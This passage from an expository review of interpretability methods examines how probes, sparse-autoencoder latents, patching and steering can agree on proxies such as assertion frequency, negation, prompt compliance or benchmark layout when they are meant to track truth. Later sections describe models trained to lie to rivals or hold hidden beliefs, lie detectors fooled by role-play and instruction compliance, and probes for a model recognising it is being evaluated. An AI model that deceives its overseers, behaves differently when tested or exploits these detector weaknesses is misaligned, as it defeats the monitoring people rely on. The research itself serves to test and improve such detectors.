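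One reason a probe and the best single latent disagree may be that the autoencoder spreads a property over many latents. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) found this in a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. On F1, where a perfect detector scores 1, an ordinary probe scored 0.85 for helices (coiled stretches) and the best single latent scored 0.73. For strands (flat stretches), the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. But a probe that read all the latents together recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's score in the main part of the network. So if a truth probe and the best truth latent disagree, the dictionary may have split one feature across several latents.

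For triangulation, having methods with independent errors matters more than which method is more accurate. A latent is useful here because the autoencoder learned it without labels, which affect only the researcher's choice of latent. Two probes trained on the same labels can more easily pick up the same spurious correlation than a probe and a latent can.

Even so, a latent and a probe can agree because both track the same accidental pattern in a data set. One of the 113 data sets contained text by ChatGPT and text by people. A single latent distinguished them fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82, meaning that it ranked a random AI text above a random human text 82% of the time. But the latent was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the AI texts in the set were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. A linear probe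 trained on the same data set was also most active on punctuation when they ran it on ordinary text.

Changing the inputs can show that a latent tracks something narrower than its label suggests. Another latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because it was not active on the French phrase. The latent tracked the English phrase rather than mentions of living rooms in general, which more tests on English sentences would not have revealed.

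### Two properties and two methods

Psychologists had a similar problem with personality tests. Two questionnaires might give the same people high anxiety scores only because those people tick "yes" to everything. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) lists their criteria. Each measure should correlate most strongly with a repeat of itself. Measures of the same trait by different methods should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, even if those use the same method.

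Researchers already apply the matrix to AI. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts it to 56 benchmarks to test whether those supposedly measuring the same ability rank models in the same way. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) uses it for questionnaires given to language models. A trait passes if its correlation with the same trait on a second questionnaire exceeds its correlations with that questionnaire's other traits by more than 0.40 on average.

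The traits here could be truth and frequency of assertion, and the methods could be a linear probe and an SAE latent. In an invented example, T is the truth of a statement and A is how often people assert it. The researcher uses a decorrelated test set, so T and A are independent. The readings for truth are

linear probe = 0.8T + 0.4M₁ + noise

SAE latent = 0.7T + 0.3M₂ + noise

Each M is an unwanted influence that comes with the method, such as the length of a statement. The readings for assertion have the same form, with A in place of T. All variables are standardised, and the noise is independent and differs each time the researcher retrains the probe or dictionary. In the second column of the table, the supposed truth readings also have A in place of T, so they track assertion instead.

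| Correlation between | Truth readings track truth | Truth readings track assertion |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe and its repeat | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| An SAE latent and its repeat | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Truth by both methods | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Assertion by both methods | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Truth and assertion, both by linear probe | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Truth and assertion, both by SAE latent | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Truth by one method, assertion by the other | 0 | 0.56 |

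The two truth readings have a correlation of 0.56 in both cases, so their agreement alone doesn't show whether they track truth or assertion. In the last three rows, truth readings that track truth agree with each other much more than with the assertion readings, while those that track assertion agree with the assertion readings at least as well as with each other.

This works only if truth and assertion are uncorrelated in the test set. If they had a correlation of 0.8, as they might in ordinary text, the two linear probes would have a correlation of 0.67 even if each tracked the right property. This is higher than the 0.56 correlation between the two truth readings, so a good truth probe would fail the test. Like the test set, the matrix can expose only the proxies the researcher thought to include.

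The seed studies provide evidence only for the rows that compare a reading with its repeat. Those rows are useful because they show how much noise limits the agreement between two readings of the same property. In this example, the correlation between the linear probe and the latent could not exceed √(0.80 × 0.58), or about 0.68, even if their repeatable parts were identical. But the rows for repeats are the same in both columns. If a supposed truth latent reappears in 95 more dictionaries, that is good evidence that it reflects something reproducible in the network's activations, but it could still track either truth or assertion.

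## What intervening on a feature adds

A truth latent that reappears in 96 dictionaries and has a good match in three other networks may still have no effect on what its own network does. That evidence comes only from reading activations. To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature's activation and see whether the output changes.

### Information that the network ignores

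Each block of a transformer includes a wide layer of neurons that affects the rest of the network only through one table of weights, W. In the smallest GPT-2 model, W turns the activations of 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers. With so many more inputs than outputs, there are at least 2,304 independent directions v for which Wv = 0, and for each of them

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

Adding v to the activations h therefore changes nothing downstream. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call such directions causally disconnected in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and point out that they can still distinguish one prompt from another. So a probe might identify true statements perfectly using a direction that has no effect on the network's answers.

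Even when a network uses a property, the best probe may have the wrong direction for changing it. Suppose one neuron carries truth plus some noise, and a second neuron carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second neuron's activation, which truth doesn't affect.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the best directions for probing are also the best for steering in three language models from different families. They tried a range of directions, from a probe that corrects for noise to the plain difference between the average activations on true and false answers. They set each direction's strength so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. The best probes had an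 AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, but steering with the best truth probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering with the plain difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the plain difference.

Three kinds of intervention can more directly test whether a network uses a feature. Ablation shows whether the network needs the feature, patching shows whether the feature's value is enough to change the answer, and steering shows whether more of the feature pushes the output in a consistent direction. An ablation that changes nothing doesn't prove the feature was unused, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for its removal.

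### Patching one statement into another

Suppose a language model reads a statement and answers "true" or "false". A researcher has found a candidate truth feature, whose direction is the unit vector d, and wants to know whether the model uses it. The researcher measures the output with z, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "true" to the probability of "false". When z is positive, "true" is the more probable answer.

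1. The researcher runs the model on "Paris is the capital of France" and records z and the activation vector hₛ at a chosen layer, on the last token before the answer.
2. The researcher runs the model on "Paris is the capital of Peru" and records z and the vector h at the same place.
3. The researcher runs the model on the Peru statement again, but replaces h with

   h + (d · hₛ − d · h) d

This sets the feature to its value on the France statement and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged.
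4. The researcher compares the new z with the two earlier ones.

In an invented example, z is 3 for France and −3 for Peru, and the feature's activation is 2.5 for France and −1.5 for Peru, so the patch adds 4d. If z then rises from −3 to 0.6, the patch has produced 3.6 points of the 6-point difference between the two statements, and the model's output for the Peru statement now slightly favours "true" instead of "false".

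The result means little without comparisons. Copying the whole vector hₛ shows how much of the difference passes through this layer and token. A patch of the same size along a random direction shows how easily any disturbance changes the answer. Patching the other way, from Peru into France, should lower z. A researcher would also repeat the experiment on many pairs, since one pair could be unusual.

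### Long's acceptance rule

*Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) turns tests like these into a rule for accepting or rejecting claims about circuits, which are sets of a network's internal parts that supposedly do a job together. A circuit could be as small as one feature. Long calls the rule triangulation, but its viewpoints are variants of the input, not separate networks. It resembles Ludwig's walker, who looks at the same tree from two places.

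The rule starts with a property of the input, π(x), such as the meaning of a sentence. A reference family is a set of inputs that share this property but differ in surface form, such as the same sentence in English, German and Spanish. Let M(x) be a score for the model's output on input x, such as z. The circuit must then pass three tests.

Necessity: M(x) − M(x with the circuit ablated) ≥ τ₁

Sufficiency: s × [M(x with the circuit patched from y) − M(x)] ≥ τ₂, where π(y) ≠ π(x)

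Invariance: |M(x with the circuit patched from y) − M(x)| ≤ ε, where π(y) = π(x) but the surface differs

The researcher fixes the thresholds τ₁, τ₂ and ε in advance. The sign s is +1 or −1, depending on which way the change of property should move the score. Sufficiency also requires that the patch move the circuit's activations by no more than a set distance. When x and y are in different languages, a learned map translates the activations before the patch. Patching parts of the network that carry only surface information, such as the text's language, must change the score by no more than ε.

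The researcher draws many interventions at random and calculates the share whose results match the prediction. The rule accepts a circuit only if this share reaches a threshold η in each language or style, so the effects of ablation and patching must both hold across the whole family. To choose η, the researcher runs the procedure on placebo circuits, such as random ones, and sets the threshold high enough to reject nearly all of them.

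Long proposes testing the rule on translation and comparing it with four existing methods. In translation, a circuit might carry the gender of the person a sentence describes. The paper describes the models, data and expected outcomes but reports no results, so we don't know how many plausible circuits the rule would reject.

Under this rule, a feature that tracks how often people assert a statement, rather than whether it is true, could pass all three tests for the truth feature. For example, "People use only a tenth of their brains" keeps its meaning when translated into French or German, but it is a popular myth in those languages too. Testing for invariance rules out proxies tied to the wording, such as language or script, but not those that survive translation. Long acknowledges that the quality of the reference families is decisive and that several circuits may pass.

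### Carrying a direction into another network

Interventions can also strengthen comparisons between networks. If a direction from network A has the same effect in network B, the two networks share more than correlated activations. SharedSAE's topic latents passed such a test in four models, but their directions came from joint training. Other researchers fit a map between two already trained networks, then transfer a direction they did not use to fit it.

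The map usually has the form

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

where h_A and h_B are the two networks' activations on the same text. A steering direction is a change in activations, so the constant b cancels and the direction v becomes Mv. A probe instead needs a second map, N, which the researcher fits from B back to A. Its direction w then becomes Nᵀw, by the same algebra as for two models with identical predictions.

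In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a probe moved from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Steering vectors that changed the language of the model's replies also worked when moved between two sizes of Gemma-2. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes finding steering vectors in a small model and mapping them into a larger one. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted such a map using only the vectors two models use to score possible next words. Steering vectors mapped from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models mostly had similar effects in the 8-billion-parameter model.

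Transfer between models of different families is a harder test. Sadeghi and Becker moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, using maps fitted on 12,800 neutral texts. Moved probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. Moved steering directions kept 44 to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the texts about truth and sentiment less well than neutral text.

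In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested a stricter kind of map, a rotation, which can't stretch or skew the space. For each word, they calculated the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted the rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, in 56 transfers between models from different families. Steering towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they compared these side effects across 2,499 other words. In middle layers, the side effects of the rotated vector had a correlation of 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own vector. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85, and a rotation fitted on shuffled words did no better than zero.

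The vectors also worked in a model that processes images. Murphy and Brostow added moved vectors, such as "elephant minus dog", to one half of a picture that showed the same animal or object twice. The model then named the new object in that half on 92% of tests, compared with 0.05% without steering. In image classifiers never trained on text, moved vectors raised the right class in every pair of models, but the effect was 23% as large as that of the classifier's own vector, and about two-thirds of it also went to closely related classes.

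These results are good evidence that separately trained networks use corresponding directions in similar ways, but weaker evidence about what the directions track. Murphy and Brostow define each vector by the word it makes a model produce, so a vector for "true" could transfer perfectly without revealing what leads either model to produce "true". We should also expect some transfer between models that make similar predictions, and a map can transfer a frequency direction as readily as one for truth.

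### Patches that create their own effect

An intervention is informative about a network's normal workings only if it puts the network into a state that could normally occur. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a patch can fail this requirement. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations always lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Patching the second neuron's value from (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1). Each neuron's value is normal, but the combination never normally occurs because it is about 1.41 from the origin.

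Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods, including patching with sparse autoencoders, moved activations outside their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network, but it is a serious problem if it activates a pathway that normal inputs leave inactive. The patch may then produce the expected answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

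Makelov and colleagues had already described how this can happen. Take a layer with two directions. The first differs between true and false statements but is causally disconnected. The second can change the answer but is dormant, meaning that it has the same value on both kinds of statement. With simple numbers, the activations are (1, 0) for a true statement and (−1, 0) for a false one. Now patch from the true statement into the false one along the diagonal d = (0.71, 0.71). The feature's value is 0.71 on the true statement and −0.71 on the false one, so the patch adds about 1.41d, or (1, 1), and the result is

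(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The dormant direction now has the value 1, which neither statement produces, and the answer changes. Without the intervention, this layer has no influence on the answer, but the change makes it look as if the network stores truth along the diagonal. Copying the whole vector would have given (1, 0) and left the answer unchanged.

They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect, and found such a direction in GPT-2, in a layer that earlier work had judged to contribute almost nothing to the task. They also found the illusion in factual recall and argued that it should be common. A 2024 reply by Wu and colleagues disputed their interpretation, including their view of how often such cases arise in practice.

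Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general way to detect the problem. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of patching the whole vector. In the two-direction example, patching along the other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), gives (0, −1), which moves the answer just as far the opposite way. The two effects cancel, as they should if patching the whole vector has no effect. So patching one part can have a larger effect than patching the whole only when patching the rest moves the output the opposite way.

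DAS often scores higher than copying the whole vector, typically two to three times as high on the CausalGym benchmark. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. A researcher who learns a truth direction with DAS should therefore also report the effect of the whole vector, and should not treat a larger effect as stronger evidence.

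Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to test how readily interventions would find them. The pathways were inactive on all the normal prompts, so the models behaved as before. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase about someone such as a king. When the planted pathways involved neurons outside their normal range, they supplied more than half of the decision in 81 to 100% of the cases where DAS succeeded. Measuring how unusual the patched activations were did not help identify these cases, so a limit on distance like the one in Long's rule may not be enough. Checking for abnormal activity further downstream worked better, except when every neuron stayed within its own normal range.

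The planted pathways show what DAS does when such a pathway exists. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task, but only when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the direction it would normally find. The illusion therefore seems uncommon in the cases they could check, though their method can miss pathways that keep each neuron within its normal range.

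Moving a direction to a second network may also help here. A dormant direction hardly varies on ordinary text, so a map fitted on that text has little information about the direction and should transfer little of an illusory effect. None of these studies tested this, but if it holds, it would be a reason to combine patching with a comparison between networks.

### What an effect leaves open

Even a patch that works through the network's normal pathways leaves the central question unanswered. Suppose truth affects how often people assert a statement, which affects the feature, which affects the answer:

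truth → assertion → feature → answer

A patch sets the feature's value directly, so it tests only the last arrow. The result would be the same if the first two arrows were different or missing. In the patching example, the France statement is both true and often asserted, and the Peru statement is neither, so either a truth feature or a frequency feature could raise z from −3 to 0.6.

Sadeghi and Becker looked for an "unknown" direction by comparing questions that a model could answer correctly with questions that it couldn't. Steering along this direction made the models say "I don't know" more often, by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where their wrong answers had been unstable. But the models had already declined to answer 68 to 92% of the questions labelled "unknown", so the direction might track either a lack of knowledge or the fact that the model is about to decline. Steering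 would have much the same effect in either case.

Use is one of the four conditions that the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) for saying that an internal state represents what a model believes. The other three are accuracy, coherence and uniformity. An accurate state is mostly right on subjects the model should know about. A coherent state is logically consistent, so a statement and its negation don't both count as true. A uniform state works the same way across subjects.

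A feature that tracks how often people say a sentence could meet the condition of use while failing the others. People rarely say either "Paris is the capital of Peru" or "Paris is not the capital of Peru", so the feature would have a low activation on both, although one of them must be true. It would also have a low activation on most correct sums, which violates uniformity. The condition of use instead rules out directions that a probe can read but the network doesn't use, which are unlikely to refer to anything.

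Intervening on a feature can sometimes show more about what it tracks if the researcher looks at several effects instead of one. For example, a researcher could ask a model both whether a statement is true and whether many people believe it. Increasing a truth feature should change the first answer more than the second, while increasing a frequency feature should do the reverse. This is similar to Millikan's view that a state's content depends on what the rest of the system does with it.

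Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should match each claim to the kind of evidence it needs. If a probe can predict from a layer whether a model will refuse a request, the researcher may say that refusal is readable there. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that the intervention has this effect under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the layer is the model's mechanism for refusal. Joshi and colleagues add that interventions can't determine a feature's meaning precisely, and that two concepts that always change together in the data can't be separated.

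By this standard, patching supports the claim that a model uses a feature when it answers, but not the claim that the feature tracks truth. Suppose a model has no better way to judge a statement than by how often people assert it. Its frequency feature would then have all the effects expected of a truth feature. If a separate feature handled the question about popularity, those effects would include the right answers to both that question and the one about truth. On Millikan's view, the frequency feature arguably represents truth and misrepresents the brain myth as true. On Neander's view, which looks at what the feature responds to, it represents frequency, and does so accurately. More patching wouldn't settle that disagreement, but on either view the feature would fail to track truth.

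## When networks and probes agree on a proxy

Patching could not separate truth from assertion because the statements about France and Peru differed in both. A decorrelated test set, which includes rarely stated truths and popular falsehoods, can separate them. Researchers have run comparable tests on probes for truth, for lies and for whether someone is testing the model, and on networks that recognise objects in photographs. In each case, several networks or probes had agreed, and a proxy explained at least part of the agreement.

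A general reason to expect this is that networks represent easy properties more strongly and more consistently than hard ones. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two properties of its input, one a simple linear function and the other a complicated nonlinear one. It computed both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy property explained more than 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5%.

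Networks tend to learn easy or common properties first, which partly explains this difference. They can also represent a nonlinear property in several ways that no linear map can convert into one another, so two networks may learn the same hard task and still look different. In some comparisons, networks trained only on hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easier tasks than like others trained on the same hard tasks. If assertion is easier to learn than truth, the assertion features of three networks may therefore match better than their truth features, even if every network has both.

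### Truth and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks as probes on short statements, labelled true or false, about topics such as animals, cities and companies. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for Meta's language model LLaMA 30B. They left scientific facts out of the training data, and the probes were right 81 to 83% of the time on that topic, depending on the layer. Success on a new topic looks like good evidence that a probe tracks truth.

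Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on the negated facts fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. They trained new probes on more data, including the original facts and negated statements about companies, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

The probes probably responded to a mixture of cues, because their accuracy on negated statements lies between what two simple proxies would produce. People seldom write negated facts, so a probe that tracked only assertion would call nearly all the negated statements false and be right about half the time. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right on only about 18%, the share it got wrong before the statements were negated.

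Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that needs no labels, Contrast-Consistent Search, which Burns and colleagues had introduced in 2022. The probe reads a statement and its negation and gives each a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋. Training minimises the average of

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second when one of them is close to 0. A probe that tracked truth would make both terms small, but so would one that tracked the word "not". On LLaMA 30B, the probes reached a low loss but were only 50 to 57% accurate. In the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for statements with one.

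Additional logical constraints would rule out some proxies, but not all. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals 1. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would therefore be just as consistent as a probe for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list other candidates that also fit their labelled data, such as "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by most Westerners". Errors in the labels can favour such a proxy. For example, one statement labelled as a scientific fact was that humans have five senses, which people often repeat but which isn't clearly true.

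*Truth is Universal*, a 2024 paper by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, offers an explanation for the failure on negations. It treats a statement's activations as

h = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is an average, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G carries truth in the same way for both kinds of statement, while t_P reverses when the statement contains a negation. A probe trained only on ordinary statements can't distinguish the two and may use their sum, t_G + t_P. Once the average is subtracted, its reading on a negated statement is

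τ (t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = τ (‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe gives the wrong sign on negated statements, even though the network has a direction that would give the right sign. The classifier in *Truth is Universal* models the two directions separately, with a reported accuracy of 94% on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. *Social Priors* (2026) used the same approach on Qwen3-32B and obtained an AUC of 1.0 on both ordinary and negated statements. Less capable models may have no such direction, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable ones.

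In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network still distinguished true statements from false ones after they altered the text. They trained new probes on each altered version. The alterations included typos, stray punctuation, negation, translation and a word order like Yoda's in *Star Wars*. They measured how unfamiliar the altered statements were to the model by their perplexity, which is high when the model gives the actual words a low probability.

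With Llama 3.1 8B, two kinds of probe and a third method, asking the model directly, all had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original wording. All three did worse as the statements' perplexity rose, and this held across the four model families. Translating the statements into French or Spanish hurt the nonlinear probe even though it hardly changed their perplexity. Negating them did not hurt that probe, so Haller and colleagues attribute the earlier failure on negated statements to the probe's training, not the network.

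Their result could mean that the network represents familiarity, which happens to accompany truth, or that it represents truth but computes it reliably only for familiar wording. Familiarity alone seems unlikely to explain such a high AUC on simple facts. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the probability models assigned to the last part of statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Models generally assigned higher probabilities to ordinary statements, whether true or false, than to statements about fictional or made-up things. A feature that tracked only this kind of familiarity would therefore also be active on many false statements.

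### Truth and doing what the prompt asks

For chatbots, another proxy for the true answer is the answer they are supposed to give. Developers train chatbots to answer truthfully, so the two are usually the same. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) separates them with a game. The prompt contains a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model is supposed to tell an ally that number and tell a rival the other one.

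Jayabahu trained a probe for the secret number on a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned, through rewards, to lie to every rival. The probe's training data included only conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, its AUC at the final layer was 0.006, so it almost always ranked the two numbers the wrong way round. Three separately rewarded copies of the model gave nearly the same result. The networks agreed because the probes tracked the prescribed answer in each of them, rather than the secret number.

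The training labels make this possible. With an ally, the secret number and the prescribed answer are always equal, so training a probe for one is the same calculation as training it for the other. More conversations with allies would not help distinguish the two. With a rival, the number and the answer are always opposite, so their AUCs must add up to 1, and an AUC of 0.006 for the number means an AUC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

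Probes trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 for the secret number on the same activations. They had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not account for the whole improvement. Because the prompt states the number, the new probes may only be detecting a copy of it.

In another experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both perfectly accurate on conversations with allies. When both were tested on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Two probes can thus agree completely on ordinary inputs but disagree almost completely when the proxy no longer matches the truth.

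The same problem affects many published probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined nine probes for truth, lies or deception, one of which they had adapted to chat from another. They had three language models play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and compared the characters' answers with the normal assistant's.

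For Llama 3.3 70B, seven of the nine probes separated true from false answers at least moderately well, most with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a prompt describing a character, while every true answer followed the assistant's usual prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues put both true and false answers after the same character's prompt, one probe's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44.

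To find out what the probes were tracking, the researchers built three test sets in which a suspected proxy matched the false answers instead of the true ones. In the likelihood set, examples in the prompt made a false answer more probable than a true one. In the belief set, the prompt described a character who privately held a false belief but might or might not express it. In the compliance set, the prompt asked for the answer to "7 + 6" in square brackets, and the choice was between (13), which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and [11], which follows the format but is incorrect.

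| Property given to the false answers | AUC of eight earlier probes | AUC of the ninth | AUC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| A character's belief | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Compliance with an instruction | 0.03 to 0.39 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The test of compliance is the most revealing. An AUC well below 0.5 means that a probe consistently scored the false answer higher, so the eight probes agreed with one another and were nearly all badly wrong. They were trained on different data and read the model's activations at different places, but in nearly all of that data the honest answer was also the obedient one, or the one the model would normally give. The ninth probe's AUC of 0.96 isn't evidence that it tracks truth, because its scores tend to be reversed, with an AUC of only 0.20 on the original answers.

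von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe partly on questions where the prompt told the model always to give the wrong answer. They point out that its perfect scores are therefore unsurprising. Its AUC of 0.976 on true and false answers under the same character's prompt is better evidence, because its training data contained no such characters. On Gemma 4, however, one of the older probes passed all three tests almost perfectly and then had an AUC of only 0.171 on the characters. It was evidently tracking some further proxy that the three tests did not include.

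Agreement across many networks doesn't solve this problem either. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) compared four lie detectors on 31 language models given prompts that encouraged them to lie. All four worked better on more capable models. But on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) takes a more optimistic view of probes, presenting them as effective detectors of sabotage and deception. In one of its tests, researchers keep a question only if the model gives the same answer ten times out of ten, then add a hint that pushes the model towards a different answer. They compare honest and deceptive answers to the same question, so the subject of the question can't act as a proxy for deception. Following the hint can still be a proxy, because the deceptive answers in this test are the ones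 that follow it. The paper's other tests, including one on political censorship, don't depend on such a hint, so success on all the tests would be stronger evidence that a probe tracks deception.

### Being tested and looking like a test

A model that behaves well only when someone is testing it would make safety tests misleading. Researchers have therefore looked for a feature that tracks whether a prompt is part of an evaluation. They usually train a probe to distinguish standard benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. Benchmark questions often have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, which ordinary requests seldom have.

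Early studies checked for some simple proxies. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reported a probe with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. It concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation rather than simply exploiting spurious correlations. Neither length nor special characters alone could explain the result, but the comparison does not rule out a multiple-choice layout, which involves more than either.

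Another approach is to match the prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts with the same style, length and topic. In each pair, one prompt read like a user asking for help and the other mentioned a test or benchmark. Matching makes it unlikely that the probe tracks layout, but the probe could still be tracking words such as "benchmark".

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied a prompt's purpose and format independently. A language model rewrote ordinary user requests as benchmark-style questions, and opening lines from a collection of test dialogues served as casually worded evaluation prompts. Devbunova then trained two probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one in the usual way and one on all four combinations of purpose and format.

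| Prompts | Usual probe calls them evaluation | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual layout | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary use, casual layout | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The usual probe followed the rigid layout almost perfectly. Formality was not the proxy, because rewriting the ordinary requests in a formal, academic tone without that layout had almost no effect. Probes on four other layers gave nearly the same result, classifying between 94.3 and 94.6% of the requests rewritten in the layout as evaluation. Comparing only these five probes would have shown excellent agreement.

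The second probe's success shows that the activations contain information about more than layout, but not that the model recognises an evaluation. Both sets of ordinary prompts came from the same collection of users' conversations, and the evaluation prompts came from other datasets, so the probe could have learned to recognise the source. The casual evaluation prompts also contain few signs that they belong to a test. A stronger check would use new sources for all four kinds of prompt, and more than one model.

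### Places and the company their names keep

Language models seem to contain maps of the world. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of nearly 40,000 places from the activations that the places' names produced in three sizes of Llama 2. For the largest model, the probes explained about 91% of the variance on places left out of the probes' training, and probes on the smaller models did nearly as well.

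The proxy here is which names occur together in text. Writers mention Lyon alongside Grenoble more often than alongside Osaka, partly because Lyon and Grenoble are close together. Louwerse and Zwaan showed in 2009 that the co-occurrence of names in newspapers is enough to estimate roughly where large American cities are. Any model that learns to predict ordinary text will pick up these associations, so we should expect several models to agree whether or not they represent location itself.

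Gurnee and Tegmark also tested their probes on whole countries left out of the training data. The probes did worse, though still better than chance. This suggests that the probes relied partly on country-specific associations, but a network with a slightly distorted map could produce the same result.

A better test would include pairs of distant places that writers often mention together, such as London and New York, and pairs of neighbouring villages that they seldom mention together. A researcher could also tell the model about an invented town 300 kilometres north of Lyon and check whether the probe places it about that far north of Lyon. Association with Lyon alone would put the town near Lyon.

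### Textures and fragile patterns

Levinstein and Herrmann compare truth probes with an image classifier that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them and then mistakes a cow on sand for a camel. Vision researchers had already found subtler proxies in the objects themselves, such as texture. In a 2019 study, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22% of ResNet-50's.

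All four standard networks in that study favoured texture. They had learned from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs in which small patches of an object's surface are often enough to identify it. The preference depended heavily on this training data. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on copies of the photographs with the textures replaced by those of random paintings, it chose the shape 81% of the time.

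A 22-billion-parameter vision transformer that Google described in 2023 chose shape over texture 87% of the time when the two conflicted. In 2025, Burgert and colleagues suppressed one kind of cue at a time instead of setting two against each other, and concluded that networks like ResNet-50 rely mainly on local shapes, not texture. A network's choice between two conflicting cues doesn't necessarily show how much it uses each in normal pictures.

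Networks also agree on patterns that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 by training a network on deliberately mislabelled pictures:

1. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.
2. They changed each training photograph very slightly until the classifier put it in a different category, chosen at random. A photograph of a dog might still look like a dog to a person but count as a cat to the classifier.
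3. They gave each changed photograph its new category as its label, so that most of the labels looked wrong to people.
4. They trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

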